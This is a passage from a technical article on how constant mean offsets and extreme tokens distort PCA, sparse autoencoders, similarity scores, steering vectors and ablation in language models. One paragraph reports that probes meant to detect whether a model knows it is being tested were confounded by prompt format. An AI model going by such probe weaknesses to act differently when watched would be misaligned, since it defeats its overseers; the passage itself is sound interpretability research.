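Dropping extreme tokens by vector length removes their dominance in a model where dropping tokens by position might not. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, dropping the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors reduced PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Holmström and colleagues also measured an average cosine of 0.99 between random token vectors in that model, so its ordinary tokens probably share a strong offset too. The leading direction of an uncentered SVD of all its tokens would then point toward the extreme ones, and that of an SVD of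 the rest would probably point along their mean.

The misleading cosine in the example also occurs in a real model, Pythia-1.4B, where the cosine between centered PC1 and the mean was 0.949. But the mean fraction is only about 0.03 if the long vectors account for nearly all of the squared scores and the other tokens score near zero.

These extreme directions arise in training, whereas mean offsets appear even in networks with random weights. In three untrained copies of Pythia-160M, centered PC1 held at most about 5% of the variance. In the trained model, its share rose from 10% after layer 0 to 93% after layer 3, stayed near that level through the middle layers, and was 64% after the last layer. The final normalization, which gives the tokens' vectors similar lengths, reduced it to 6%. The leading direction can therefore be very different before and after a normalization step, even in the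 same layer.

Vision transformers have the same problem. In DINOv2, centered PC1 explained 96% of the variance across image patches. After Delisle and Tan redirected the activity of 50 neurons from the patches to an extra token and left that token out of the analysis, PC1's share fell to 4%.

### What the direction encodes

Scores along the direction set by extreme tokens vary between inputs, so the direction meets the narrow definition of a feature used here. It distinguishes a few special tokens from all the others. In Pythia-1.4B, the tokens' scores on centered PC1 had a correlation above 0.999 with the lengths of their activation vectors.

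Delisle and Tan tested whether the direction also carries information about the text. They trained classifiers on activations averaged over up to 64 tokens, for four tasks involving sentiment, topic and emotion. Classifiers given only the PC1 score had an average accuracy of 38–40%, close to guessing. Those given the full activations reached 80–86% in most models, and removing PC1 changed this by less than 0.2 percentage points.

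The model still depends on this direction, since replacing every token's score on PC1 with the overall average raised the prediction loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each position instead left the loss at 2.60, as expected if the score depends on position and not on the text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44. Extreme tokens at varying positions would explain this, because a position average would then be wrong for both the extreme and the ordinary tokens.

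An ablation experiment alone could therefore be misleading about whether the leading direction represents an important concept. Removing the direction damages the model, but the damage may come from disturbing attention sinks.

### Effects on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few learned directions, which researchers interpret as features. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before training their SAEs, so a missing centering step did not cause the problems they found.

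They trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds and ranked each SAE's features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed one. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run. Of 50 features chosen at random, about 27 had no close match.

The instability arises because an SAE can rebuild a single dominant direction in many ways. Suppose that the signal is a·v, where v is the dominant direction, and let u be any unit vector perpendicular to v. The SAE can use the two directions

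d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u and d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u.

If each member of the pair has a coefficient of a/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is a·v. The choice of u is arbitrary, so different runs can produce different pairs. Removing one member leaves the other's u component uncancelled, with a squared error of a²/(4 cos² θ). If cos² θ is 0.03, this is about eight times the error from removing both. Features of this kind can therefore rank as highly important even though the model has no corresponding concept.

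Two further results support this explanation. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position from the loss used for ranking in GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. When they instead removed PC1 from the data before training and added it back to the SAE's output, recurrence rates in affected models rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

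The dominant direction also inflates explained variance, the usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs its input. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 held 99.89% of the variance, and the SAEs reconstructed it almost perfectly. They explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed about 33% of the variance outside PC1 (0.037% of the total, out of 0.112%).

The size of this gap depends on how researchers scale the data. OpenAI's published SAEs for GPT-2 normalize each token's vector first, which prevents long vectors from dominating. For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share outside PC1 was 10.9 times the overall unexplained share on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on the normalized ones.

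## When the mean direction carries information

A component with a mean fraction near 1 comes from something the rows of X have in common, which may still be meaningful. If every input in a dataset has the same property, the model's representation of that property becomes part of the mean.

### How a feature splits between mean and variance

Suppose a model represents a feature along a unit vector f, with strength a in a fraction p of the inputs and strength zero in the rest. The average score on f is pa, and the average squared score is pa². The squared average accounts for p²a² of this, which leaves

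pa² − p²a² = p(1 − p)a²

for the variance. A share p of the feature's energy therefore goes into the mean and a share 1 − p into the variance. The table gives the amounts in units of a².

| Fraction of inputs with the feature | Average squared score | Part in the mean | Part in the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
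| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Centered PCA uses only the last column, so a feature present in 95% of inputs looks no larger than one present in 5%. A feature present in every input at the same strength has no variance, so centered PCA can't find it, however strong it is. An uncentered SVD uses the second column, so it favors common features.

The strength of a real feature usually varies. If it averages a, with a standard deviation of s, across the inputs that have the feature, the mean's share is p × a²/(a² + s²). Even a feature present in every input then has some variance that centered PCA can capture.

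With many features and a constant offset b, the mean vector is

μ = b + Σⱼ pⱼaⱼfⱼ.

The mean mixes the offset b with every feature that is common in the data, and one dataset alone can't separate them. If b is zero and a single feature dominates, the mean and centered PC1 both lie along that feature. Kim and You prove that centering leaves the leading direction unchanged in this case, so v₁ is both the mean direction and a feature direction.

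### What the inputs in a dataset share

The argument against interpreting the mean is that it can't help distinguish one input in the dataset from another, because subtracting μ from every row doesn't change any difference xᵢ − xⱼ. Centering the activations also doesn't limit a linear probe, which computes w · x + c, because it only changes the constant c that the probe has to learn. By the narrow definition used here, anything constant over a dataset is not a feature of that dataset.

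But it may be a feature of a larger one. In a dataset of French text, the model's representation of French is part of the mean. Adding an equal amount of English text lowers p from 1 to 0.5 and moves half of that representation's energy into the variance. More generally, if a fraction q of the rows comes from dataset A and the rest from dataset B, the covariance of the combined data is

S = qS_A + (1 − q)S_B + q(1 − q)(μ_A − μ_B)(μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ.

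The last term contains the difference between the two means, which does not appear in the covariance of either dataset alone. If the means are far enough apart, the direction of this difference becomes centered PC1.

This happens with languages. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) combined activations from pairs of languages in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. At the final layer, a classifier using only the first principal component identified the language with 96–100% accuracy for every pair.

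A single language's mean also contains much besides the language. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) averaged each language's activations over the same texts, translated into every language. Because the content was the same across languages, they treated the average of all the language means as the content and subtracted it from each mean. What remained was specific enough to a language that adding it to the activations made three models more likely to answer in the requested language. The subtracted average must also contain any offset that the model adds to all text, so "content" only partly describes it.

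In activations on mathematical text, the same component can be informative for one comparison and useless for another. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built a vector for each of 136 concepts, such as rings and metric spaces, by subtracting a baseline from the average activation on texts about the concept. When the baseline was non-mathematical text, vectors for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.80 with each other in one model and 0.82 in another. They also had an average cosine of 0.71–0.74 with a "mathematics direction", the mean for general mathematical text minus the mean for texts on subjects such as law and cooking. The shared component therefore largely reflects the topic of mathematics, which helps distinguish a text about rings from a recipe but not from a text about graphs.

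To compare concepts with one another, Gangloff subtracted the average over all the concepts. Centering necessarily brought the average cosine to zero, so a more useful test is whether the vectors still reflected how the concepts are related. This test scored texts about one structure on its parent, a more general structure that includes it, and on unrelated structures. With the centered vectors, a randomly chosen parent ranked above a randomly chosen unrelated structure 90–91% of the time, compared with 62–78% when general mathematical text was the baseline.

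### Difference-in-means and the background mean

Researchers usually find a direction for a concept by comparing two datasets. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the standard recipe, called difference-in-means: average the activations over inputs that show the concept, average them over inputs that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. In the notation above, with plus and minus signs for the two datasets, the result is

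μ₊ − μ₋ = Σⱼ (pⱼ⁺ − pⱼ⁻)aⱼfⱼ.

Subtracting one dataset's mean activation from the other's cancels the offset b and every feature that is equally common in both, so the result depends only on how the datasets differ.

When no matched opposite is available, the same paper subtracts the mean of the whole dataset instead. This gives the same direction but a shorter vector. If a fraction p of the dataset shows the concept, then

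μ₊ − μ = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋).

For a behavior present in 90% of the examples, only a tenth of the difference remains, so errors in estimating the means matter more.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, argue for subtracting a background mean even when the concept has no natural opposite. They wanted vectors for activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. Their argument starts by writing each activation from a target dataset, such as fantasy stories, as

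xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ,

where f represents what the dataset has in common, b is an offset present in all of the model's activations, and vᵢ is specific to the individual token. If the vᵢ are independent and average zero, they cancel in a large sample, and the target mean approaches αf + b, where α is the average of the αᵢ. The offset b is large and tells nothing about fantasy stories in particular. Averaging activations over a sample of ordinary training text gives an estimate of b, and subtracting it leaves αf.

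They illustrated this in GPT-2 XL with stories from three genres, ranking the vocabulary by each token's dot product with a genre's mean activation. At layer 29, the top five tokens were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the background mean, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering". Because the background was web text, subtracting its mean would not have removed a component found only in stories. The five words must therefore come mainly from a part of the mean that stories share with ordinary text.

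At layer 1, where GPT-2 XL's activations have only a small offset, the lists for the three genres already differed before the subtraction. Jorgensen and colleagues also report that centering improved steering at GPT-J's best layer, though not at every layer.

The argument has two weak points. If the background text also contains the target feature, the subtraction removes part of that feature. Also, f stands for everything that distinguishes the target dataset from the background, so a vector computed from fantasy stories may represent storytelling or the style of the model that wrote them, as well as fantasy.

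The second problem affects any difference-in-means direction. Several studies have compared test prompts with ordinary ones to find a direction that represents whether a model is being tested. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that two such directions agreed far less when they came from differently worded prompts than from two halves of the same prompt set. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a standard probe labeled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests once they were rewritten in a benchmark format such as multiple choice. Training on data in which format and context varied independently reduced this to 7.2%. Format had been a feature with a different p in the two datasets, so it was part of the difference between their means.

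A probe trained by least squares points in yet another direction, Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance of the activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that Δ estimates the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes, while the probe gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for other reasons. The probe detects the concept better, but its direction is a worse guide to how the model represents it.

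### When centering would delete the signal

Sometimes each row of the matrix is a difference between two activation vectors. For example, a researcher might record a model's activations on pairs of texts, one that shows some behavior and one that doesn't, and subtract the second vector from the first. This cancels any offset the two vectors share. If the behavior shifts the activations in the same way in every pair, that shift is the mean of the rows.

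Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider the ideal case where every difference equals the same vector v*. The mean is then v*. Centered PCA finds no variance, so PC1 is undefined. An uncentered SVD would return the direction of v*, with a mean fraction of 1.

They also prove that adding the mean difference to the negative examples brings them closer to the positive ones, in average squared error, than adding any other constant vector. This holds for averages in general and doesn't guarantee better steering, so they tested the mean difference on seven behaviors with a Llama chat model. It gave the highest accuracy on all seven. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, it reached 90%, compared with 68% for PCA on the differences.

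Whether PCA fails in this way depends on how researchers arrange the pairs. Suppose that a fraction q of the differences equal v* and the rest equal −v*. Their mean is (2q − 1)v*, and the mean fraction is (2q − 1)². Centering reduces every difference to zero if q is 1 and has no effect if q is 0.5, because the mean is then already zero. *Representation Engineering* (2023) runs PCA on normalized differences and notes that random pairings often work well. Random pairing mixes the signs, which keeps the signal in the variance.

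*EasySteer* (2025) describes a steering library with two versions of PCA that differ in this respect. "Diff PCA" runs PCA on the differences dₖ, so a PCA function that centers its input will first subtract their average. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which gives the rows dₖ/2 and −dₖ/2. These rows already average zero, so centering them does nothing, and their second moment is a quarter of that of the dₖ. The first component is therefore v₁ from an uncentered SVD of the differences, which means Center PCA keeps the shared shift despite its name.

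In other cases the shared shift is a nuisance. The method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) looks for a direction that represents truth, using two copies of each question, one with "Yes" appended and one with "No". The two activations differ partly because of the answer word, which has the same effect in every pair, and partly because one answer is true, which has the opposite effect when the correct answer changes. As *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) describes, the method first subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", which removes the constant effect of the answer word. If "Yes" and "No" are correct about equally often, the effect of truth is almost unchanged. The first principal component of the normalized differences then often separates true answers from false ones.

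*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, the earlier example of a deliberately uncentered SVD, uses three rows, each the difference-in-means direction for one kind of unanswerable question: missing evidence, an unsolvable math problem or a false premise. The cosines between the rows ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 across three models. The leading direction of the SVD held 55–67% of the total squared singular values, and its cosine with the plain average of the rows was at least 0.99. The rows' scores on it were all between 0.60 and 0.88, which implies a mean fraction of about 0.97 or more. A value this high would point to an offset in raw activations, but here it shows that the three difference-in-means directions share a component.

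If the pairwise cosines among the three rows all equal ρ, the leading component's share is (1 + 2ρ)/3, and the leading direction is exactly the average. Centering then removes that direction. The three centered rows form an equilateral triangle in a plane perpendicular to it, where every direction has the same variance, so PC1 is arbitrary.

The same formula shows why, as the paper warns, a leading component alone is weak evidence that the directions share anything. Three perpendicular directions (ρ = 0) have nothing in common, but the leading component still holds a third of the total. The 55–67% should be compared with 33%, not zero. For two directions, the baseline would be 50%.

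The paper also tested the direction by steering. Adding it raised abstention to 88–93% on answerable questions from a fourth benchmark, which was not used to find the direction. On the original three benchmarks, the rate was 78–100%, compared with at most 13% for a random direction of the same size. However, the direction also made models abstain too often in open-ended conversation, so it may represent a general tendency to withhold answers.

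Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same choice because they usually include a decoder bias, a constant vector added to every reconstruction, which can absorb the mean. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) leaves this bias out when training an SAE on steering vectors, so that the learned directions have to account for each whole vector, including what the vectors share.

### Constant directions that affect the computation

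A model can depend on a direction that carries no information about the input. A bias is the simplest example, because later layers are trained with it present and removing it disrupts them. Showing that a model depends on the mean direction therefore does not show that the direction represents something.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which removes both its average and its variation. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which removes only the variation. If zero ablation hurts the model's performance and mean ablation doesn't, the component works like a bias. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used mean ablation on the first-layer attention heads of a small model trained to continue number sequences. The mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper concludes that the layer acts as a bias. The massive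 activations in LLaMA2-7B also act as biases.

Zero ablation alone can't support such a conclusion because zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. How much this matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both zero and mean ablation on units important for grammar and correlated the resulting drops in accuracy. The correlation was 0.988–0.999 in five model families whose average activation was close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages were often far from zero. The paper appears to have averaged over all units together. If so, an average near zero doesn't rule out a long mean vector, since positive and negative coordinates would cancel.

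A constant direction can also be both functional and informative. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models finetuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five positions. Although this average can't distinguish one text from another, it reflects the finetuning topic. When they translated it into tokens, 20–80% of the top 20 were relevant to that topic at the best position. An AI agent with these results and a few test prompts identified the broad purpose of the finetuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models.

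Minder and colleagues think the constant arises because all the finetuning examples share a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they replaced the finetuned model's component along the average difference with the original model's. The loss on the finetuning data rose in all three models tested, so the constant had been useful there, but the loss on ordinary text fell in two of them. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the finetuning data weakened the trace so much that the agents no longer reliably identified the topic. This fits the arithmetic above, because the topic was then present in only half of the training examples and always representing it would have been a worse strategy.

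### Dense latents in sparse autoencoders

SAEs provide less direct evidence about directions that are nearly always active. Some of an SAE's learned units, called latents, are dense, meaning they are active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected these were artifacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B by removing the dense latents' directions from the activations and training a new SAE. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations.

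Some of these latents have identifiable roles. Certain latents track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One group lies in directions that barely affect the scores of individual next tokens. A large component in such a direction can still make the model's predictions less confident, because it increases the divisor in RMSNorm and so shrinks all the scores. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues ablated latents of this kind, some changed the uncertainty of the predictions much more than random latents did. The strongest latent had a much smaller effect when the researchers held the divisor fixed.

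Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE latent can't be negative, so two are needed to represent a quantity that can lie on either side of the decoder bias. One such pair consistently reconstructed most of the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. These latents were not readily interpretable, and they persisted when the SAE's size or sparsity changed.

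If every token had the same score on a direction, the decoder bias could supply it, and a pair would be unnecessary. The pair therefore suggests variation around the bias and isn't evidence that the mean is a feature. The paper also doesn't specify whether its PCA was centered, and even a centered PC1 in this model can come from the start token, as Delisle and Tan found. The cosine threshold of 0.75 is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of up to 41 degrees.

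One group of dense latents is more relevant to the mean because its directions align with the decoder bias. If the bias approximates the mean, these latents may change the size of the mean offset from token to token while its direction stays constant. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did not test this. They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

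## What goes wrong when the mean is read as a feature

A mean direction can be informative about a whole dataset, but researchers usually apply feature directions to individual inputs to rank tokens, compare models or change a model's output. An artificial example with a known answer shows how large the errors can be when the mean is mistaken for a feature.

### A planted feature

Suppose each activation vector has 100 coordinates and is the sum of a constant offset, noise, and, for a quarter of the inputs, a feature. The offset has length 10. The feature has strength 4 and lies along a unit vector f perpendicular to the offset. The noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. The figures below assume a large sample.

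The feature adds an average of 1 along f, so m² = 10² + 1² = 101. It also adds ¼ × ¾ × 4² = 3 to the variance along f, bringing it to 4. The variance in every other direction is 1, so centered PC1 is exactly f. The total variance is 103.

In the plane of the offset and f, the second moment M has diagonal entries of 101 and 5 and off-diagonal entries of 10. Its eigenvalues are 102.03 and 3.97. The leading direction v₁ is within 0.2 degrees of the mean.

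| | v₁ | v₂ | Centered PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the feature | 0.10 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Mean fraction | 0.99 | about 0 | 0 |
| Gap between inputs with and without the feature, in noise standard deviations | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Chance that a random input with the feature outscores one without it | 61% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Share of squared length (v₁, v₂) or variance (PC1) | 50% | 1.9% | 3.9% |

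The leading direction, v₁, has by far the largest share but is almost useless for detecting the feature. A researcher who also looked at v₂ would find the feature in this example, because the feature is perpendicular to the offset and nothing else in the data varies as much.

### Labels from top-scoring tokens

Researchers often label a direction by collecting the tokens that score highest on it and looking for what they have in common. In the planted data, scores on v₁ average 10.05 with a standard deviation of about 1, so nearly every token has a large positive score. The top-scoring tokens differ from the rest mainly in their noise.

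Among the 1% of inputs with the largest projections onto v₁, about 49% have the feature, compared with 25% of all inputs, because v₁ has a small component along the feature direction f. When inputs are ranked along f instead, nearly all of the top 1% have the feature. Someone reading the top examples for v₁ might well name it after the feature, although v₁ barely separates inputs that have the feature from those that don't.

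The ranking by v₁ also follows vector length. The correlation between an input's score and its squared length is 0.82 on v₁ but only 0.27 on f, because the offset makes the v₁ component a large part of the vector. If a model's activations all pointed the same way, ranking them by v₁ would be the same as ranking them by length.

Ranking the vocabulary by each token's dot product with the direction can also suggest a wrong label. For the uncentered story vectors that Jorgensen and colleagues computed at layers 29 and 40 of GPT-2 XL, words such as "massive" and "enormous" ranked near the top for every genre. A researcher who saw only one genre's list could conclude that the direction represents large size.

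Lists that differ between datasets are not necessarily informative either. At layer 1, the uncentered sports list shared little with the other two, but it was almost entirely control characters and other symbols. The centered sports list included "fists" and "gripping".

### Explained variance and effective rank

An offset also makes data appear to have fewer dimensions than they do. The next table describes the planted data with and without centering. The participation ratio, (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ², is a common measure of effective rank. It equals r when r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

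| | Uncentered | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component | 50% | 3.9% |
| Components needed for 50% | 1 | 49 |
| Components needed for 90% | 80 | 90 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 25.8 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 92 |

The size of the error depends on the measure. The stable rank and the participation ratio give most weight to the largest eigenvalue, so the offset reduces them by more than 90%. The number of components needed to reach 90% of the total changes much less, because it includes most of the noise directions with or without the offset.

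Reconstruction scores have the same problem. A method that returned the mean vector for every input would account for 101/204, or 49.5%, of the squared length, but none of the variance. Measuring errors against the total squared length would therefore give this method a misleadingly high score, much as a few extreme tokens can inflate the scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Some methods use a variance threshold to decide which directions to discard. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) follows an earlier study in building a vector for each of 171 emotions. It subtracts the average over all the emotions, then removes enough of the top principal components of activations on emotionally neutral text to explain 50% of the variance. On the planted data, this rule would remove 49 directions with centering but only one, the offset, without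 it.

### Similarity scores

Because of the offset, two random inputs in the planted data have an average cosine of about 0.5 (101/204).

Averaging over tokens raises it further. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) derives an approximation for texts whose token vectors consist of a shared mean plus independent noise. In the notation used here, for texts of T₁ and T₂ tokens,

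average cosine ≈ 1 − (V / 2m²)(1/T₁ + 1/T₂).

For the planted data, where V = 103 and m² = 101, this gives 0.92 for texts of 10 and 20 tokens and 0.99 for texts of 100 and 200 tokens. Longer texts therefore seem more alike regardless of their content.

The same effect can distort comparisons between SAEs. Researchers often train two SAEs with different random seeds and use cosines to check whether they learned the same directions. *Ablating Archetypes* examined a type of SAE that builds its directions from averages of groups of activations. Without centering, every average includes the offset, so even unrelated directions seem similar. It found that the published code did not center the activations, although the original paper described a step that would have removed the offset. But it attributes the reported stability mainly to the compared runs having started from identical directions.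 With centered data and random starting points, this type of SAE converged more slowly than an ordinary one.

Cosines between activation vectors can't compare two models with different coordinates. Researchers instead run the same inputs through both models and compare the kernel matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between every pair of inputs in each model. Uncentered kernel alignment treats the two matrices as long vectors and takes their cosine:

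Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the same formula after centering X and Y.

Suppose two models both produce activations like the planted data, but with unrelated features and noise. The models agree on nothing about the inputs, yet in a large sample their uncentered alignment is

m⁴ / Σₖ λₖ² = 10,201 / 10,524 ≈ 0.97.

Almost all of this comes from the offsets, which add 100 to every entry of both matrices. The centered score approaches zero.

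An offset in only one of the matrices can lower the score instead. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012), which introduced the centered measure, gives an example with half the points at (−1, 0), labeled −1, and half at (1, 0), labeled +1. The kernel is the dot product plus 1, which is equivalent to giving every point a constant third coordinate. The positions determine the labels, but the uncentered alignment between this kernel and the labels is only 0.71, while the centered alignment is 1.

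They also tested how well each score correlated with the accuracy of different kernels on five datasets. With centering, the correlation was 0.94 or higher on every dataset. Without centering, it was 0.86–0.99 on four of them but −0.45 on the fifth, a DNA classification task, where kernels with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

Leaving the mean in also appears harmless in a recent language model result. *ACE* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized subnetworks. It uses CKA to decide which parts of a model can share the small modules added in finetuning. In the model OLMoE, average accuracy was 75.70% with centered CKA and 75.44% with uncentered CKA. Each figure comes from one run, and the centered method alone varied from 75.30% to 75.84% across three seeds, so the difference may be noise. The grouping depends on how pairs rank by similarity,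 and an offset that raises all the scores may leave that ranking mostly unchanged.

Centering is now the usual practice. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares representations across models, centers them by default. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes the centering step in CKA as removing the influence of mean offsets. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* recommends CKA as unaffected by a shift along the mean, but its printed formula has no centering step, so adding the same vector to every row changes the result unless X and Y are already centered.

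A centered score can also be too high when the sample is small. For the two unrelated models above, centered CKA would be about 0.08 with 1,000 inputs and 0.48 with 100, because chance correlations between 100 noisy coordinates add up. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) examines sampling error and replaces CKA's normalized score with a distance between the two kernels, but keeps the centering.

### Steering vectors

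Steering with a vector adds any offset it contains to the model's activations. In the planted data, using v₁ to move an activation by the feature's full strength of 4 would take a vector of length 39 and add 38.8 along the offset, nearly four times the offset's normal size. Steering with the average of the inputs that have the feature works better but still adds a second copy of the offset. Subtracting the overall mean from that average leaves 3f, which contains no offset.

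In the best-known test of this, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tried steering on three kinds of task, using models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 families. In the first task, GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments, and two classifiers rated the continuations for toxicity and sentiment. A steering vector from "loving" text gave less toxic and more positive continuations with centering than without it. The centered vector also did better than the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate".

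The second task was to steer stories toward fantasy, science fiction or sports. Centered vectors made words from the target genre more frequent, but the comparison was with an unsteered model, so it doesn't measure the benefit of centering.

The third task, which used function vectors, provides the clearest numbers. A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. Jorgensen and colleagues computed one for each of six tasks by averaging GPT-J-6B's activations on prompts that contained examples. At layer 15, the average accuracy was 45.7% with centering and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French. The other four tasks, including antonyms and plurals, improved only slightly.

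Layer-to-layer differences in average cosine did not predict where centering helped, contrary to the expectation that it would help most where the offset was strongest. The offset may therefore not fully explain the gain.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares two baselines to subtract from a concept's average activation in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. One is the average for text without any target concept, and the other is the grand mean, which is the average of all the concept averages. The grand mean gave better results in all three models on AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores concept expression, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2. In Llama, it scored about 0.6, compared with 0.31 for the other baseline. Subtracting either baseline cancels a constant offset, so the gain must come from something else that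 the grand mean removes, such as features common to many of the concepts.

Their results also include a method that subtracts the average of the negative examples from each positive example, then takes the first right singular vector, v₁, from an uncentered SVD of the resulting matrix. The rows of this matrix average to the difference in means, so v₁ points toward that difference but tilts toward directions of high variance. On AxBench, v₁ scored 0.33 in Qwen3-8B and 0.44 in Gemma-2-9B, while the plain difference in means scored 0.41 and 0.48. The tilt may explain the lower scores, since the mean was the signal here and v₁ was a less accurate version of it.

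Xenos and colleagues also tested how much a centered vector's performance drops when another property accompanies the target concept. They built datasets in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic group. The grand-mean vector then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583 but required topic labels. Their method, which keeps only directions along which the target concept's activations are larger than those of other concepts, reached 0.543 without topic labels.

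### Ablation

When researchers ablate a direction to test whether a model uses it, the result depends heavily on whether they replace its scores with zero or with the average score. The next table gives the average squared change in the scores for the planted data.

| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 102.0 | 1.03 |
| f | 5 | 4 |

Zero-ablating any component of an uncentered SVD changes the activations 1 / (1 − mean fraction) times as much as mean-ablating it, which is about 99 times as much for v₁. Zero ablation changes the activations 20 times as much along v₁ as along the feature, whereas mean ablation changes them about four times as much along the feature as along v₁. The size of a change doesn't determine how much it harms a model's predictions, but zero ablation could make v₁ look essential just because later layers depend on the offset.

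Mean ablation also has a weakness. In the planted data, it gives every input a score of 1 on f, a quarter of the feature's full strength, although the most common score is about 0. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed using the most common value instead, which they call peak ablation. They tested it on individual coordinates of attention heads' outputs, before the matrix that maps them to the residual stream. The table shows accuracy after they ablated a random half of these coordinates in three language models and an image classifier, ViT. Resampling replaces the values with those from a random sequence of tokens.

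| | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampling | 27.5% | 26.1% | 24.8% | not tested |

Mean ablation did slightly better than zero ablation in the three language models, but the gap was larger than the reported variation between runs only in Mistral. With 90% of the coordinates ablated, zero ablation did slightly better than mean ablation in RoBERTa and ViT, though all the models performed very badly at that level.

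Despite these small differences, the choice may still matter for a leading direction. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of the coordinates they studied had values centered near zero, so zero ablation had little offset to remove. By contrast, v₁ has a large average score whenever it points along a large mean.

A newer test on attention heads also found a modest difference between zero and mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples. Most of the damage therefore came from removing the part of the heads' outputs that varied between inputs.

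Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replace a component's output with the constant that least damages the model's predictions, so that the remaining damage better reflects the loss of information. At the first token position, a component's output is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. They leave that output unchanged, even in their version of zero ablation.

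## How to remove the mean and check the result

Researchers use three main methods to keep the mean out of an SVD. They subtract the mean vector from every row, project out the mean direction, or run an uncentered SVD and drop its first component. On the planted data above, the leading direction left by each method has a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 with the feature, but on other data the methods can give very different results.

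### Three ways to remove the mean

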